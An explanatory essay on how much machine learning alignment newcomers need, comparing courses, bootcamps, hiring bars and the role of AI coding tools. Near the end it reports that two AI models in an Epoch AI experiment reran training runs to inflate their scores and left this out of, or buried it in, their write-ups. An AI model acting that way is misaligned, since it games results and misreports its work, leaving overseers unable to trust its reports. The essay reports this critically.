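# How much machine learning newcomers need before starting AI alignment work

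## The optional machine learning primer and the question it raised

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend. Almost all these systems are built with machine learning (ML), which means fitting them to data instead of writing out their rules. The current ones use deep learning, which is ML with neural networks of many layers. Anyone who wants to work on alignment therefore has to decide how much ML to learn first. Published advice ranges from two hours of introductory material to more than a thousand hours of study. Much of that gap arises because advisers have different jobs in mind, and following an argument about neural networks takes far less study than running experiments on them.

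Newcomers keep asking how much machine learning they need. In July 2025 a computer science undergraduate asked how deeply one needed to understand linear algebra, model training and version control to contribute to a research project. The question appeared in *AMA*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum where staff from 80,000 Hours, Successif and other careers organisations took questions. One respondent called it a hard question and advised working backwards from a particular goal. Another learner, in *build knowledge base first or backchain*, asked what ratio of advance study to filling gaps along the way produces the quickest insight.

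AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF) is a reading and discussion course that began in Cambridge in 2021. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks about as well as people. Richard Ngo, who designed the curriculum, started it with a short, optional introduction to machine learning, numbered week 0.

### Kinds of work and levels of knowledge

Empirical work in alignment involves running experiments on existing models. Conceptual work uses arguments and definitions, and sometimes mathematics. A standard example is agent foundations, a research programme associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that aims to find mathematical frameworks for describing an AI embedded in the world it reasons about. Governance work deals with the laws, standards, institutions and company policies that shape how people build and use AI.

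*Careers in Beneficial AI Research* (Gleave, 2020) divides technical research more finely by skill, into software engineering, ML implementation (turning a research idea into a working model), ML research direction (having good ideas and designing experiments) and theory (building abstractions and reasoning mathematically). Adam Gleave was then a PhD candidate at Berkeley who interviewed prospective research engineers, and Ngo later reprinted the passage in AGISF's careers reading. In Gleave's admittedly approximate mapping, research engineers have a lot of ML implementation skill and some software engineering, while deep learning researchers need both implementation and research direction. Agent foundations is primarily theory, so a theorist might need hardly any of the ML implementation skill that a research engineer could not start without. The scheme does not cover governance, though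 Gleave thought that field benefited from having some people with technical backgrounds.

"Knowing machine learning" also has a range of meanings. At minimum, it means conceptual literacy, the ability to explain how a neural network is trained without being able to build one. It can also mean implementation skill, the ability to write, run and debug code that trains or studies a network. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* (Mukobi, 2022) sets out a seven-step path for self-taught learners, and two of the steps cover implementation. In one, learners train a small network on a standard task such as recognising handwritten digits. In the next, they write the core training algorithms from scratch and finish up to three projects of 10 to 20 hours each.

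Reproducing a published result is harder still, because the learner has to rebuild someone else's experiment and get similar numbers. Ngo, quoted in *advice on pursuing technical ai safety research*, advises starting with something very simple, such as an image-classification paper, and expecting some trouble matching results that the original researchers may have picked from their luckiest runs. One replication normally takes a beginner one to six weeks full time, according to *Ryan Carey on how to transition from being a software engineer* (2019). Mukobi recommends doing at least five replications. Staff at most of the empirical safety organisations had told him that implementing a recent paper efficiently is a sign of a strong engineering candidate.

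Leading research means choosing the question and designing the experiment to answer it. Gleave expected this to take a long time to learn, usually alongside experienced researchers in a PhD programme or an industrial lab.

Mukobi put each of his seven steps at 100 to 200 hours or more, or 700 to 1,400 in total. Those figures deserve some caution because he called them very rough, did not yet hold a research engineering job, and had drawn the path from other guides and conversations without having done all of it himself. The total also includes learning to program and reading about AI safety, so an experienced software engineer would already have done a good part of it.

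### What week 0 contained

AGISF grew out of a reading group in Cambridge that discussed AI safety papers and blog posts. Nobody had made clear whether newcomers needed technical ML knowledge. Many got lost and did not return, while the experienced members kept explaining the same basics. Ngo offered to write an onboarding curriculum. EA Cambridge, the local effective altruism group, piloted it in early 2021 and that summer ran it online for 168 participants and 28 facilitators.

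Week 0 was for people who had not met the basics of ML or wanted to revise them. Everyone else could skip it. Ngo, in *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, gave reading times in the version that preceded the February 2023 round:

- 20 minutes for his own short introduction to ML
- 40 minutes for two animated videos by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, on what a neural network is and how it learns
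- 10 minutes for a demonstration of Codex, an OpenAI model that writes code
- 60 minutes of a lecture on reinforcement learning, the branch of ML in which a system learns from rewards

That comes to 130 minutes. The 2021 version had the same core without Codex, and added reading for anyone unfamiliar with basic statistics such as linear regression.

In the other weeks, small groups discussed the readings for an hour and a half. Week 0 had a lecture and group exercises instead, because it was meant to bring people with little ML up to speed quickly, and people new to neural networks have little to debate about them. The lecture slides, AGI Safety Fundamentals' *Session 0*, introduce learning as curve fitting. Given data on people's ages and happiness, for example, one assumes a curve of the form y = ax³ + bx² + cx + d and looks for the values of a, b, c and d that fit best. A curve with too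 few parameters misses the pattern, and one with too many also fits the noise. Neural networks have billions of parameters, yet fitting noise hurts them much less than researchers expected. The slides then cover how networks learn, reinforcement learning, and how computing power, algorithms and data contribute to progress.

One of the exercises, which went a little deeper, asked what would happen to a deep network without its "nonlinearities", the simple bending functions that each artificial neuron applies to its input. Ignoring constants, a layer without one multiplies its input x by a matrix. Two such layers compute W₂(W₁x), which equals (W₂W₁)x. W₂W₁ is another matrix, so a hundred layers would be no more expressive than one, and the network could fit only straight-line relationships.

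### One step of gradient descent

The central idea in any such primer is gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters during training. Working through one step by hand illustrates the level a primer aims for.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, w, and its loss, the number that measures how wrong it is, equals (w − 3)². The best value is obviously 3, but the method has only the slope of the loss to go on. That slope, the gradient, is 2(w − 3). At a starting point of w = 0 the loss is 9 and the gradient is −6. Gradient descent moves w against the gradient, by an amount that depends on a chosen learning rate, here 0.1:

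w = 0 − 0.1 × (−6) = 0.6

The loss falls to (0.6 − 3)² = 5.76. At the new point the gradient is −4.8, so a second step takes w to 1.08 and the loss to about 3.69. Each step closes a fifth of the remaining distance to 3. A learning rate of 1.1 would have moved w to 6.6 on the first step and raised the loss to 12.96, and every later step would have overshot by more. Training a large language model applies the same kind of update to billions of parameters, using an algorithm called backpropagation to compute the gradient for each.

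Someone who can follow this and explain why the learning rate matters has a good part of conceptual literacy, but may not know how to program the loop or what to check when the loss stops falling.

Even so, the idea is useful in a course made up mostly of arguments. In week 2 participants met goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns an undesirable goal even though its designers rewarded the right behaviour. Ngo explained it through the update step. Reinforcement learning uses the reward to adjust the system's parameters, but the system does not refer to the reward while carrying out a task, so its motivations need not match the reward it trained on. A reader who thinks of the reward as a rule that the program looks up will miss this point.

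### Mixed backgrounds in the first large cohort

Besides offering the primer, AGISF's organisers addressed the differences between participants by grouping similar people together. They ranked the summer 2021 participants by their own estimate of each person's ML expertise, knowledge of AI safety and career stage, then formed groups of about five from people close together in the ranking. They ranked facilitators in the same way. Facilitators did not need a strong ML background. In the organisers' rough categories, 11 of the 28 counted as computer science undergraduates, and only four had an ML doctorate or worked in ML professionally.

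The summer round opened with a talk by Ngo for participants with little or no ML background. The published feedback doesn't rate the talk separately, so the evidence on the primer is indirect. About 83% of those who returned the final survey had felt comfortable contributing to discussions, 11% had "kind of" felt comfortable, and 2% had not. Some of the uncomfortable participants felt less knowledgeable than their peers, and facilitators thought it was important to match people by expertise. Participants tended to still be confused by ideas from alignment itself, such as inner and outer alignment (whether a system adopts the goal it was trained on, and whether that goal was the right one). Gradient descent was not a common complaint. A few people wanted more ML because they found the readings too philosophical.

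All this is mildly encouraging for a short primer, but only 83 of the 168 participants filled in the form. People who felt lost and stopped participating were probably less likely to fill it in.

### Entry requirements since then

The stated requirement has barely changed, although the primer has moved. For the 2023 round, Ngo required no background in ML but expected "some fluency in basic statistics and mathematical notation". He also made allowances within the course, often assigning a blog post instead of the paper it described and letting people with less background in reinforcement learning skip some formal definitions.

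By early 2025 the primer was no longer part of the course and had become almost an entry requirement. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, a five-day version of about 15 hours whose last round began that February, was for people who already understood neural networks, gradient descent and the main drivers of AI development. Applicants who did not could take a separate introductory course first. Programming and ML skills were still not strictly required.

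BlueDot Impact, the non-profit that took over AGISF, now runs a 30-hour successor called *Technical AI Safety* for "technical people". It requires only a rough understanding of how developers train and fine-tune language models, what part data, algorithms and computing power play, and what gradient descent does. A two-hour online course, AI Foundations, is enough to teach this. BlueDot Impact designed AI Foundations for people with nothing beyond high school mathematics and made the mathematical exercises optional. The course's summary of gradient descent is loose. It describes the method as optimising a network's "reward function", but gradient descent changes the network's parameters, and outside reinforcement learning there is usually a loss rather than a reward.

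A reading group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offers a primer of about the same length, *Week 0*. It is optional and self-paced, and the organisers expect most participants to skip it. The group has no formal prerequisites and aims for conceptual understanding over hands-on expertise. The primer has two learning objectives, to explain at a high level how neural networks learn and to describe the basic architecture of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. About two hours of 3Blue1Brown videos are enough to meet both. Ngo's 2021 primer also took around two hours, but about half of it was on reinforcement learning; the topics have since changed with the technology.

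That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these courses share materials. Two of MIT's optional readings were also on Ngo's list, and *Unit 1* of an introductory BlueDot Impact course still offers two 3Blue1Brown videos that he assigned in 2021. Nobody appears to have compared two hours of machine learning preparation with ten.

### Following a course and doing research

These requirements are for following a course, and none of the organisers presents them as preparation for research. Ngo said that his curriculum did not aim to teach practical programming or ML, and he referred people who wanted those skills to other courses. BlueDot Impact describes its technical course as a way to become a strong candidate for competitive fellowships, where the research training happens.

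Research roles differ in the kind of knowledge they require, not just the amount. In *AI safety technical research*, 80,000 Hours says that strong software engineers could apply immediately for roles contributing to empirical research, even without an ML background, though one helps. It directs people with very strong mathematics or theoretical computer science towards theory. An older 80,000 Hours guide, *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness*, distinguished engineering jobs on safety teams that needed no ML experience from those that required practice in implementing and debugging ML algorithms. An engineer suited to the first kind of job might know less about gradient descent than a diligent AGISF participant and still be much closer to being hired.

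AGISF ended with a project on which participants were to spend at least ten hours, and Ngo's suggestions for it show the same spread. Someone with no ML experience could train a network on a standard dataset, while someone with a lot could replicate a well-known paper on learning from human preferences. He also proposed a set of exercises on topology, diagonalisation and fixed points for anyone interested in agent foundations, which required no ML.

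## The case for learning deep learning first

Most people who recommend learning deep learning first have empirical work in mind. They argue that researchers test alignment methods on neural networks, so contributors need to know how neural networks work. The organisers of ML Safety Scholars, a 2022 summer programme for undergraduates, gave much the same reason for starting it. Thomas Woodside, who managed the programme, wrote in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that he thought deep learning mattered for every kind of safety research, including conceptual work.

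The skills also build on one another. A standard way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to produce answers that this network scores highly. A common algorithm for the last stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which discourages large changes to the model in any one update. PPO refines the policy gradient, which adapts gradient descent to rewards, and all of these methods rely on backpropagation. Someone who starts with RLHF can copy working code but will struggle to debug it.

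Advocates also think that a newcomer without the basics cannot judge a paper or notice an implausible proposal. The ML Safety Scholars curriculum included practice at this. In week one, students watched a documentary in which AI experts contradict each other, and the organisers told them that they should be able to evaluate its arguments far better by the end of the course. From week four, they summarised research papers and looked for strengths or weaknesses that the researchers had not mentioned. They also had to assess the claim that deep learning cannot be deceptive because it is "just a mechanism with some matrix multiplies and nonlinear functions". Graduates overwhelmingly liked the paper exercises, and many felt less intimidated by papers afterwards. Woodside reported no measure of whether their judgement had improved.

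Some mistakes take more knowledge of deep learning to spot than others. Two hours of videos are enough to see that nobody can make an AI honest by deleting the line of code that makes it lie, because no such line exists and a network's behaviour comes from billions of parameters. It is harder to notice that a new method may have beaten an old one only because the researchers tuned it more carefully. People who have tuned a network themselves are much more likely to think of that possibility.

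### The Center for AI Safety's courses

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that also ran ML Safety Scholars, required applicants for its Intro to ML Safety course to have "a solid background in deep learning". The eight-week online course covered empirical safety research and took 5 to 10 hours a week. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, designed and taught it.

The designers thought AGISF was the best conceptual overview of the field, but it was not meant to introduce people to empirical research, and they knew of no other course that was. They also wanted something built like a university course, with lectures, readings and assignments, so that universities could adopt it. They worried too that most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea that AI threatens human survival, which they could not assume of ML researchers. The deep learning requirement therefore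 partly reflects the audience, since many of the people they hoped to reach already knew ML but had yet to learn about safety.

The Center recommended that applicants without the background take six weeks of an introductory ML course from MIT, followed by deep learning lectures from the University of Michigan or New York University. ML Safety Scholars used much the same material. Its nine-week plan had two weeks of ML, three of deep learning, three of safety and a final project. At 30 to 40 hours a week, students would do 150 to 200 hours of ML before the safety lectures began. They needed to know differential calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or introductory statistics.

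63 students graduated and 41 dropped out. Eight of those who left said the content was harder or took longer than they had expected, though more cited personal reasons or other plans. Among graduates, 62% rated the deep learning part "very useful", and most students did well in the final exam. The survey left out everyone who had quit, so its results probably make the programme look better than it was.

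Woodside noted that deep learning was so demanding that students spent only about two weeks on safety instead of the planned three. He also found the general ML section less useful and recommended cutting it to make more time for deep learning.

### Redwood Research's bootcamp

Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, ran the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in January and August 2022. The January round lasted three weeks, according to *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley*. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day, five or six days a week, for a total of about 120 to 144 hours, plus lectures and readings.

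Redwood wanted strong programmers who were comfortable with about a year of university-level applied mathematics, including basic vector calculus, eigenvalues and eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and the eigenvalue is the factor. One use of this mathematics is choosing a learning rate. In the earlier worked example, the loss (w − 3)² has a second derivative of 2, so gradient descent diverges once the learning rate exceeds 2/2 = 1, which is why a rate of 1.1 failed. In a network with many parameters, a matrix of second derivatives replaces that single number. Near a minimum, the learning rate has to stay below about 2/λ, where λ is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

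Redwood did not require previous ML experience. It even accepted teaching assistants who did not yet know the material, as long as they had a month free to study it first.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood built the curriculum around implementing small things, because he thought people learned much faster that way than by reading papers or replicating whole ones. A mistake in a short exercise can show up within minutes, while a failed replication may take days to diagnose. He also guessed that the bootcamp would be a good use of time for many people planning to do theoretical alignment research. This is an experienced teacher's opinion, since he offered no results for theorists.

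Redwood Research hired three of the 28 participants in its January bootcamp and made an offer to a fourth, who took a job elsewhere. It also hired three of the teaching assistants. About two thirds of the participants were students who could not start work immediately, so the four offers came from a pool of about nine people. That is a high rate, but Redwood had chosen the participants from a much larger group of applicants and then watched them work for three weeks. The bootcamp was in effect a long job interview, and it is hard to say how much the teaching added. Redwood has no plans to run another.

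### ARENA in 2026

The closest current equivalent is ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, which runs a four- to five-week bootcamp in London. Its ninth round ran from 5 October to 6 November 2026. Applicants needed to code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. They took a coding test and an interview. Those who got in had about eight hours of preparatory reading and exercises on linear algebra and tools such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks.

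ARENA has an optional week 0, as AGISF did, but ARENA's is a full week of programming on topics such as backpropagation and image-recognition networks. People can skip it only if they could not otherwise attend and the organisers are confident that they know the material. Participants then spend one week on transformers and mechanistic interpretability (the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs), one on reinforcement learning, and one on evaluating language models. They spend the last week on a project.

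ARENA surveyed the 29 participants in its January–February 2026 round before and after the course, and ARENA did the same for the 26 who finished the May–June round. They rated their own skills out of 10, with these averages:

| Skill | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network fundamentals | 6.2 → 8.7 | 5.7 → 8.0 |
| PyTorch | 4.9 → 7.4 | 4.3 → 7.0 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.4 |
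| Reinforcement learning | 4.0 → 7.0 | 3.0 → 6.0 |
| Building a system trained with PPO | 5.5 → 9.0 | 2.9 → 7.6 |
| Evaluating language models | 4.5 → 7.9 | 3.7 → 7.3 |

The gains are large and similar in both rounds, but they are gains in confidence, and there was no comparison group. Participants in the later round guessed, on average, that learning the same content alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks. One thought the speed mattered less than having the structure and motivation to learn it at all.

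There is less evidence on jobs. Six people finished the May–June round with full-time safety jobs lined up, but all six had received their offers before it started. Two others were in hiring processes that resulted from the programme. ARENA is also highly selective and does not consider itself entry-level. It received 571 applications for that round, and 12 of the 26 people who finished held doctorates or were working towards them.

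### What employers look for

Another argument for learning deep learning first is that employers test for it. 80,000 Hours collected two informal hiring tests for empirical roles. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably want to interview people who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical ML paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic would immediately interview anyone who could, in a few weeks, add a complex feature to a major ML library or fix a very serious bug in one. Three hundred hours is seven or eight weeks of full-time work, so DeepMind's test allows for a slow replication. Anthropic's tests software engineering at least as much as deep learning. Both tests predate AI coding tools that can do much of this work, so passing one probably reveals less about a candidate now.

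80,000 Hours encouraged strong software engineers to apply without an ML background. It also recommended finding out what a role requires before spending hundreds of hours on ML, since people learn a lot on the job. For roles that do require implementation skill, it estimated in its older guide that people need at least 200 hours of focused practice after the basics.

That guide follows Daniel Ziegler, who in January 2018 was a strong software engineer with only basic ML knowledge. Dario Amodei, then head of OpenAI's safety team, advised him on what to study. Ziegler and a housemate studied deep reinforcement learning full-time for about six weeks, reading 20 to 30 papers and implementing a handful of algorithms, which took two to ten days each. He then interviewed and joined the safety team as an ML engineer. He later wished he had spent a little more time on conceptual and mathematical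 fundamentals. His route was quick because he could already program well and knew which team he was preparing for.

Employers' 2026 requirements fit the advice to software engineers fairly well. Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) requires at least three years of software development, ML engineering or ML research, and experience working with research teams. Training large models is only a preferred qualification, so a software engineer without ML experience could still qualify. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) also accepts significant software experience in place of ML experience. But Anthropic also looks for some experience contributing to empirical AI research, which many software engineers lack. It says candidates do not need formal credentials or every skill the job requires.

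Farquhar and Shah (2026) write in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that DeepMind's safety team isn't looking for a single type of candidate. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed team lead Rohin Shah for 80,000 Hours, reports that demand is shifting from ML research skills towards software engineering, but that conceptual ability and good research judgement still matter.

All this favours engineering experience over deep learning coursework. A newcomer who finished ARENA with no other experience would still be almost three years short of DeepMind's minimum.

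### Learning the fundamentals in order

Another argument concerns how people learn. Someone who admitted a bias towards fundamentals replied to the learner who had asked about the ratio of advance study to filling gaps. That person conceded that starting from a problem saves time, gives direct experience of research, and always lets the learner ask what a new idea means for the case at hand.

The respondent thought this last advantage had a drawback. People who learn a tool through one problem may base their understanding of it on an unusual example, and then not think to use it elsewhere. For example, someone who has met eigenvectors only as the directions in which a dataset varies most might not think of them when a training run diverges.

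Studying a subject in its own order helps with this. The respondent also expected it to reduce the urge to rush through a topic, which tends to produce poor learning, and to give a feel for how a field progresses. The risk of this approach is learning only the textbook examples. To avoid that, the respondent suggested playing with the material and keeping an important problem in mind while studying.

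For alignment, the respondent recommended studying linear algebra, probability and similar foundations in their own right and picking up much of the rest as needed. The foundations named are mathematical, so this is a weaker argument for mastering deep learning first than it may seem.

### Early training and prior mastery

The main weakness in this case is that most of these programmes admitted people with little ML. Intro to ML Safety required deep learning, but ML Safety Scholars assumed no ML at all, and Redwood asked for programming and mathematics. ARENA still teaches the basics in week 0, which 25 of the 27 people who started its May–June round attended. The organisers evidently thought that future empirical researchers should learn deep learning early. That supports taking such a course, but it gives newcomers little reason to put off alignment until they finish it.

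Many participants in ML training programs encountered alignment before they completed that training. ML Safety Scholars had its students discuss Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* in week five, before the safety lectures began, and 29% of its graduates had already completed AGISF or a similar reading group. Eight of the 26 people who finished ARENA's May–June round came from safety work or fellowships and were adding ML skills to that work.

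Woodside also found no significant correlation between graduates' grades and whether they had previously taken an online ML course or advanced university mathematics. The analysis included only 63 people, all of whom had finished, so it could easily have missed a modest advantage.

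## The case for starting early and learning as needed

People who favour an early start agree that alignment researchers need machine learning. They recommend that newcomers learn a minimum, begin a project, and study the rest as the project requires it.

An early version of the argument was a complaint about a list of prerequisites. In July 2019, RAISE (Road to AI Safety Excellence) published the curriculum of an online course for people who wanted to get into AI safety research. It covered the foundations of logic and proof, set theory, and computability theory, which studies what a computer can calculate in principle. RAISE had aimed to make studying as easy as possible, but it had already dropped all its projects after criticism and posted the material so that people could still find it.

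One reader asked why so much mathematics was necessary. The reader argued that someone in 10,000 BC who noticed that puppies take after their parents could have thought of breeding docile sheep without knowing any genetics. The reader worried that people who had no time to learn Cantor's diagonal argument would look at the list and decide they had nothing to contribute. Another reader replied that breeding was a worrying model for AI because it works without anyone understanding why, and so gives no guarantees. An AI system developed that way would probably have hidden flaws, which the mathematics was meant to rule out. The first reader conceded that someone who knew the mathematics would probably be much better at spotting such flaws.

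The exchange was about mathematics, but in ML too, having an idea can take much less knowledge than finding out whether it works.

A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where alignment researchers discuss their work, made a broader case against long preparation. They often met people who planned to learn linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity, ML and deep reinforcement learning before starting on AI safety, and thought the plan was wrong. The length of published syllabuses encouraged it, as did a general sense that only experts may do research. Someone else compared this to waiting for a "thinking license".

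The commenter thought newcomers should start by choosing a question, which ought to take almost no time, and then look for existing research that bears on it. A reader with a question in mind knows what to skip.

### How a project shows which gaps matter

An exercise by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, illustrates the point. At each layer, a language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers called activations. The learner collects 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through GPT-2 Small (an old OpenAI model that an ordinary laptop can handle), and records the activations at a middle layer. The "steering vector" is the difference between the two averages:

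v = (average activation on happy prompts) − (average activation on sad prompts)

The learner then adds αv to the model's activations while the model writes, where the number α sets the strength, and has another AI model rate how happy the text is. If the vector works, the ratings go up.

Anyone who tries this soon finds out what they don't know. They have to understand vectors and know where the network's middle layer is. They learn that the result depends heavily on α, so they must try several values. They may also discover that a prompt's first token (a word or word fragment) tends to have strange activations and should be left out of the average. Most lists of prerequisites would leave out this detail about the first token but include eigenvalues, which this exercise never uses.

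The weakness of learning as needed is that a project only reveals the gaps in a learner's knowledge that cause visible problems. For example, a learner who forgets to leave out the first token may still get a vector that seems to work, and never discover the mistake.

### Nanda's route into interpretability

Nanda's detailed guide to learning mechanistic interpretability, published in September 2025, begins with at most one month of basics, or about 200 hours. Learners code a simple transformer from scratch, become fluent in linear algebra, and learn a few standard techniques well enough to code them on GPT-2 Small. One is activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones change the answer. Another is the linear probe, a simple classifier that tests whether the activations contain a particular piece of information. Learners may look things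 up and get help from AI, as long as they can correctly explain the core of each technique. After a month they move on, even if they don't feel ready.

Nanda recommends that learners spend the next two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. He orders research skills by how quickly learners get feedback on them. They can tell within minutes whether code works, but it takes weeks to find out whether abandoning a project was wise and months to find out whether an idea was good. He tells beginners to start with the skills that have the fastest feedback and use other people's ideas, for example by replicating a key result from a paper and extending it a little. If they have learned nothing after two hours of work, they should try another approach. After each project, they should spend at least an hour working out what went wrong.

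The learner then does research sprints of one to two weeks, switching to something else after each one unless the project is going very well. Over time, the learner takes on longer projects, chooses them more carefully and publishes the results.

Nanda also expects learners to know basic Python and introductory ML concepts before the month begins. That month is at least as long as the ML part of ML Safety Scholars, so the two camps differ less in study hours than they seem to. But Nanda's learners write interpretability code from the first month, and they stop studying on a set date rather than when they have mastered the material.

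Nanda and Smith wrote in a shorter guide that people "wildly overestimate the actual core skills required" for such research. Nanda thinks the longer guide prepares people for independent research, and often for academic labs, but that most company labs expect much stronger engineering skills because their staff share a large codebase with hundreds of others. Those skills take far longer to learn.

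### Classes and doctorates

Gabriel Mukobi's 2022 path for self-taught engineers took up to 1,400 hours, but he later warned readers to "beware of studying too much". He argued that taking another class is always easy, while most practical skill comes from doing research. He recommended one or two classes in the fundamentals, followed by many manageable projects with talented collaborators or a mentor who has time to meet. For people who already knew some coding, calculus and linear algebra, he also made a 12-hour crash course: five hours on intuition for ML, three on backpropagation and four on transformers.

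Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, told 80,000 Hours that an ML PhD had been the traditional way into the field, especially for people who wanted to do research, but that he didn't think anyone needed one. He added that people considering a PhD might not have that much time and should just work on the problem.

That last point is about how soon powerful AI will arrive and has little to do with how people learn. Mukobi puts an American PhD at about four to six years, so a student who starts in autumn 2027 would finish between 2031 and 2033. Anyone who expects AI to do most alignment research by then has a strong reason to skip a PhD. For people with longer timelines, the remaining argument is Leike's claim about skills, which is weaker because a doctorate also provides years of supervision. Mukobi thought a PhD could make sense for people with a good career reason,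 a compatible adviser and a solid idea of what to work on.

### Building on methods one does not understand

A reader of Nanda's guide was puzzled that beginners so often try to extend highly technical methods without being able to follow the original paper or see its limitations. The reader suspected overconfidence, and also thought the papers that attract the most attention tend to be the hardest to build on. A beginner inspired by such a paper may end up copying its surface features.

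The LessWrong commenter who argued against long preparation similarly warned that people who read about a technique instead of working it out for themselves may believe it is good because they have missed its flaws. But the commenter thought working everything out from first principles took far too long, and recommended practising the more general skill of finding and questioning the assumptions in an argument.

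Nanda offers more concrete remedies. He steers beginners away from papers that are highly technical or need a lot of computing power. He tells them to assume that any result is false until they have tried hard to disprove it, starting by spending five minutes listing ways it could be wrong. He also tells them to compare their method with simple alternatives. In the steering exercise, they could just ask the model to write something happy. If the request works as well as the vector, the vector may still be interesting, but it isn't a better way to control the model.

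These habits help with the errors a beginner can anticipate. Interpretability research is also prone to subtler errors, where an experiment seems to reveal something about a model but doesn't support the claim, and Nanda counts spotting these among the skills that are slow to learn. He also warns that novices often become confident in a research direction well before they can recognise a bad one. A mentor can make up for much of this inexperience. When Nanda began supervising, he was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made. The case for starting early is therefore much stronger for people with a supervisor than for those working alone.

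### Whether AI coding tools lower the bar

A friend of Mukobi's had not studied computer science but got into the 2023 round of MATS because of their good ideas about AI risk. MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. The friend had GPT-4 write most of the code for the experiments and did very well.

This is one success story, about someone who had a mentor and had been selected by MATS. But the tools have improved enormously since GPT-4, although as recently as July and August 2025 they could not do a short safety engineering job unaided. In *How much technical talent is there?*, Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) gave consulting firms three days to add a method for making a language model forget selected data to an existing codebase. Five of the eight firms earned at least a conditional recommendation. All 16 attempts by agents running GPT-5 and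 Claude Opus 4.1 failed, with scores between 30% and 40%. Most agents wrote plausible code and a coherent report, but few ran the method to completion.

By May 2026, the vast majority of people Jack Clark met at frontier labs were now coding entirely through AI systems, according to his *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells such systems, though he was describing what he saw people do.

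*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark published that October, comes close to testing research without coding. It gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to 20 models and 24 human experts. The person or model taking the test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code. Each attempt was limited to 40 hours on a single H100, an Nvidia chip for AI. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, matching the score of the best expert attempt on each task with less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An Opus 5.5 attempt cost $282 on average, and a human attempt cost $9,123.

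The more relevant part of the experiment for newcomers is that 24 people did ML research without writing any experiment code, much as Mukobi's friend had. A researcher therefore no longer has to be a good programmer to run experiments of this size. But all 24 had research experience directly related to the task, so the benchmark doesn't show how much of that experience a person needs.

Better tools also make it easier for early starters to fill gaps. Nanda recommends that learners explain a new idea to a chatbot and ask it for blunt criticism, or have it write exercises. With this help always available, learners have less reason to study linear algebra months before they need it. Nanda cautions that those who want to learn to code should first try to write the code themselves and use AI only when stuck.

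### Checking an AI's experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn found that models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. Training involves chance, so training the same network twice gives slightly different scores. The strongest human participants measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any smaller improvement from a single run. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

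Reporting only the best of several runs can make a method look better than it is. Suppose an old method and a new one both have a true score of 60, and individual runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1 point. If a researcher runs the new method ten times and reports only the best run, the reported score will be about 61.5 on average. A reader who sees one score for each method will conclude that the new one is better.

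Two models did much the same thing in an experiment by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. When Epoch compared methods over equal training time and excluded the gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%.

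Both models had rerun nearly identical training runs, which inflated their scores, as they had predicted in their internal reasoning. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups described the models' mechanisms in detail, though these did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. Owen and Bye concluded that a human would have to check all of the AI's research carefully.

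Such a check requires rather different knowledge from what a deep learning course teaches. Catching the reruns takes basic statistics and the habit of asking how many runs there were. Correcting Sol's 35% requires understanding what makes a comparison fair. To find out whether a mechanism does anything, one removes it, trains again and sees whether the score drops, which is called ablation. An AI agent can do this, but somebody has to think to ask for it. Judging whether the idea is new requires knowing the literature, which is hard to learn quickly. Mukobi expected ML engineering skill to matter less as AI got better at coding, but thought fundamental knowledge of deep learning would still help people decide which experiments to run.

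AI still struggles with research that has no clear score. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two 2026 case studies in which agents worked on the central questions of unpublished papers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and did all the engineering without help. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring function on four of their tasks, which roughly halved the efficiency of the two models they tried. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance.

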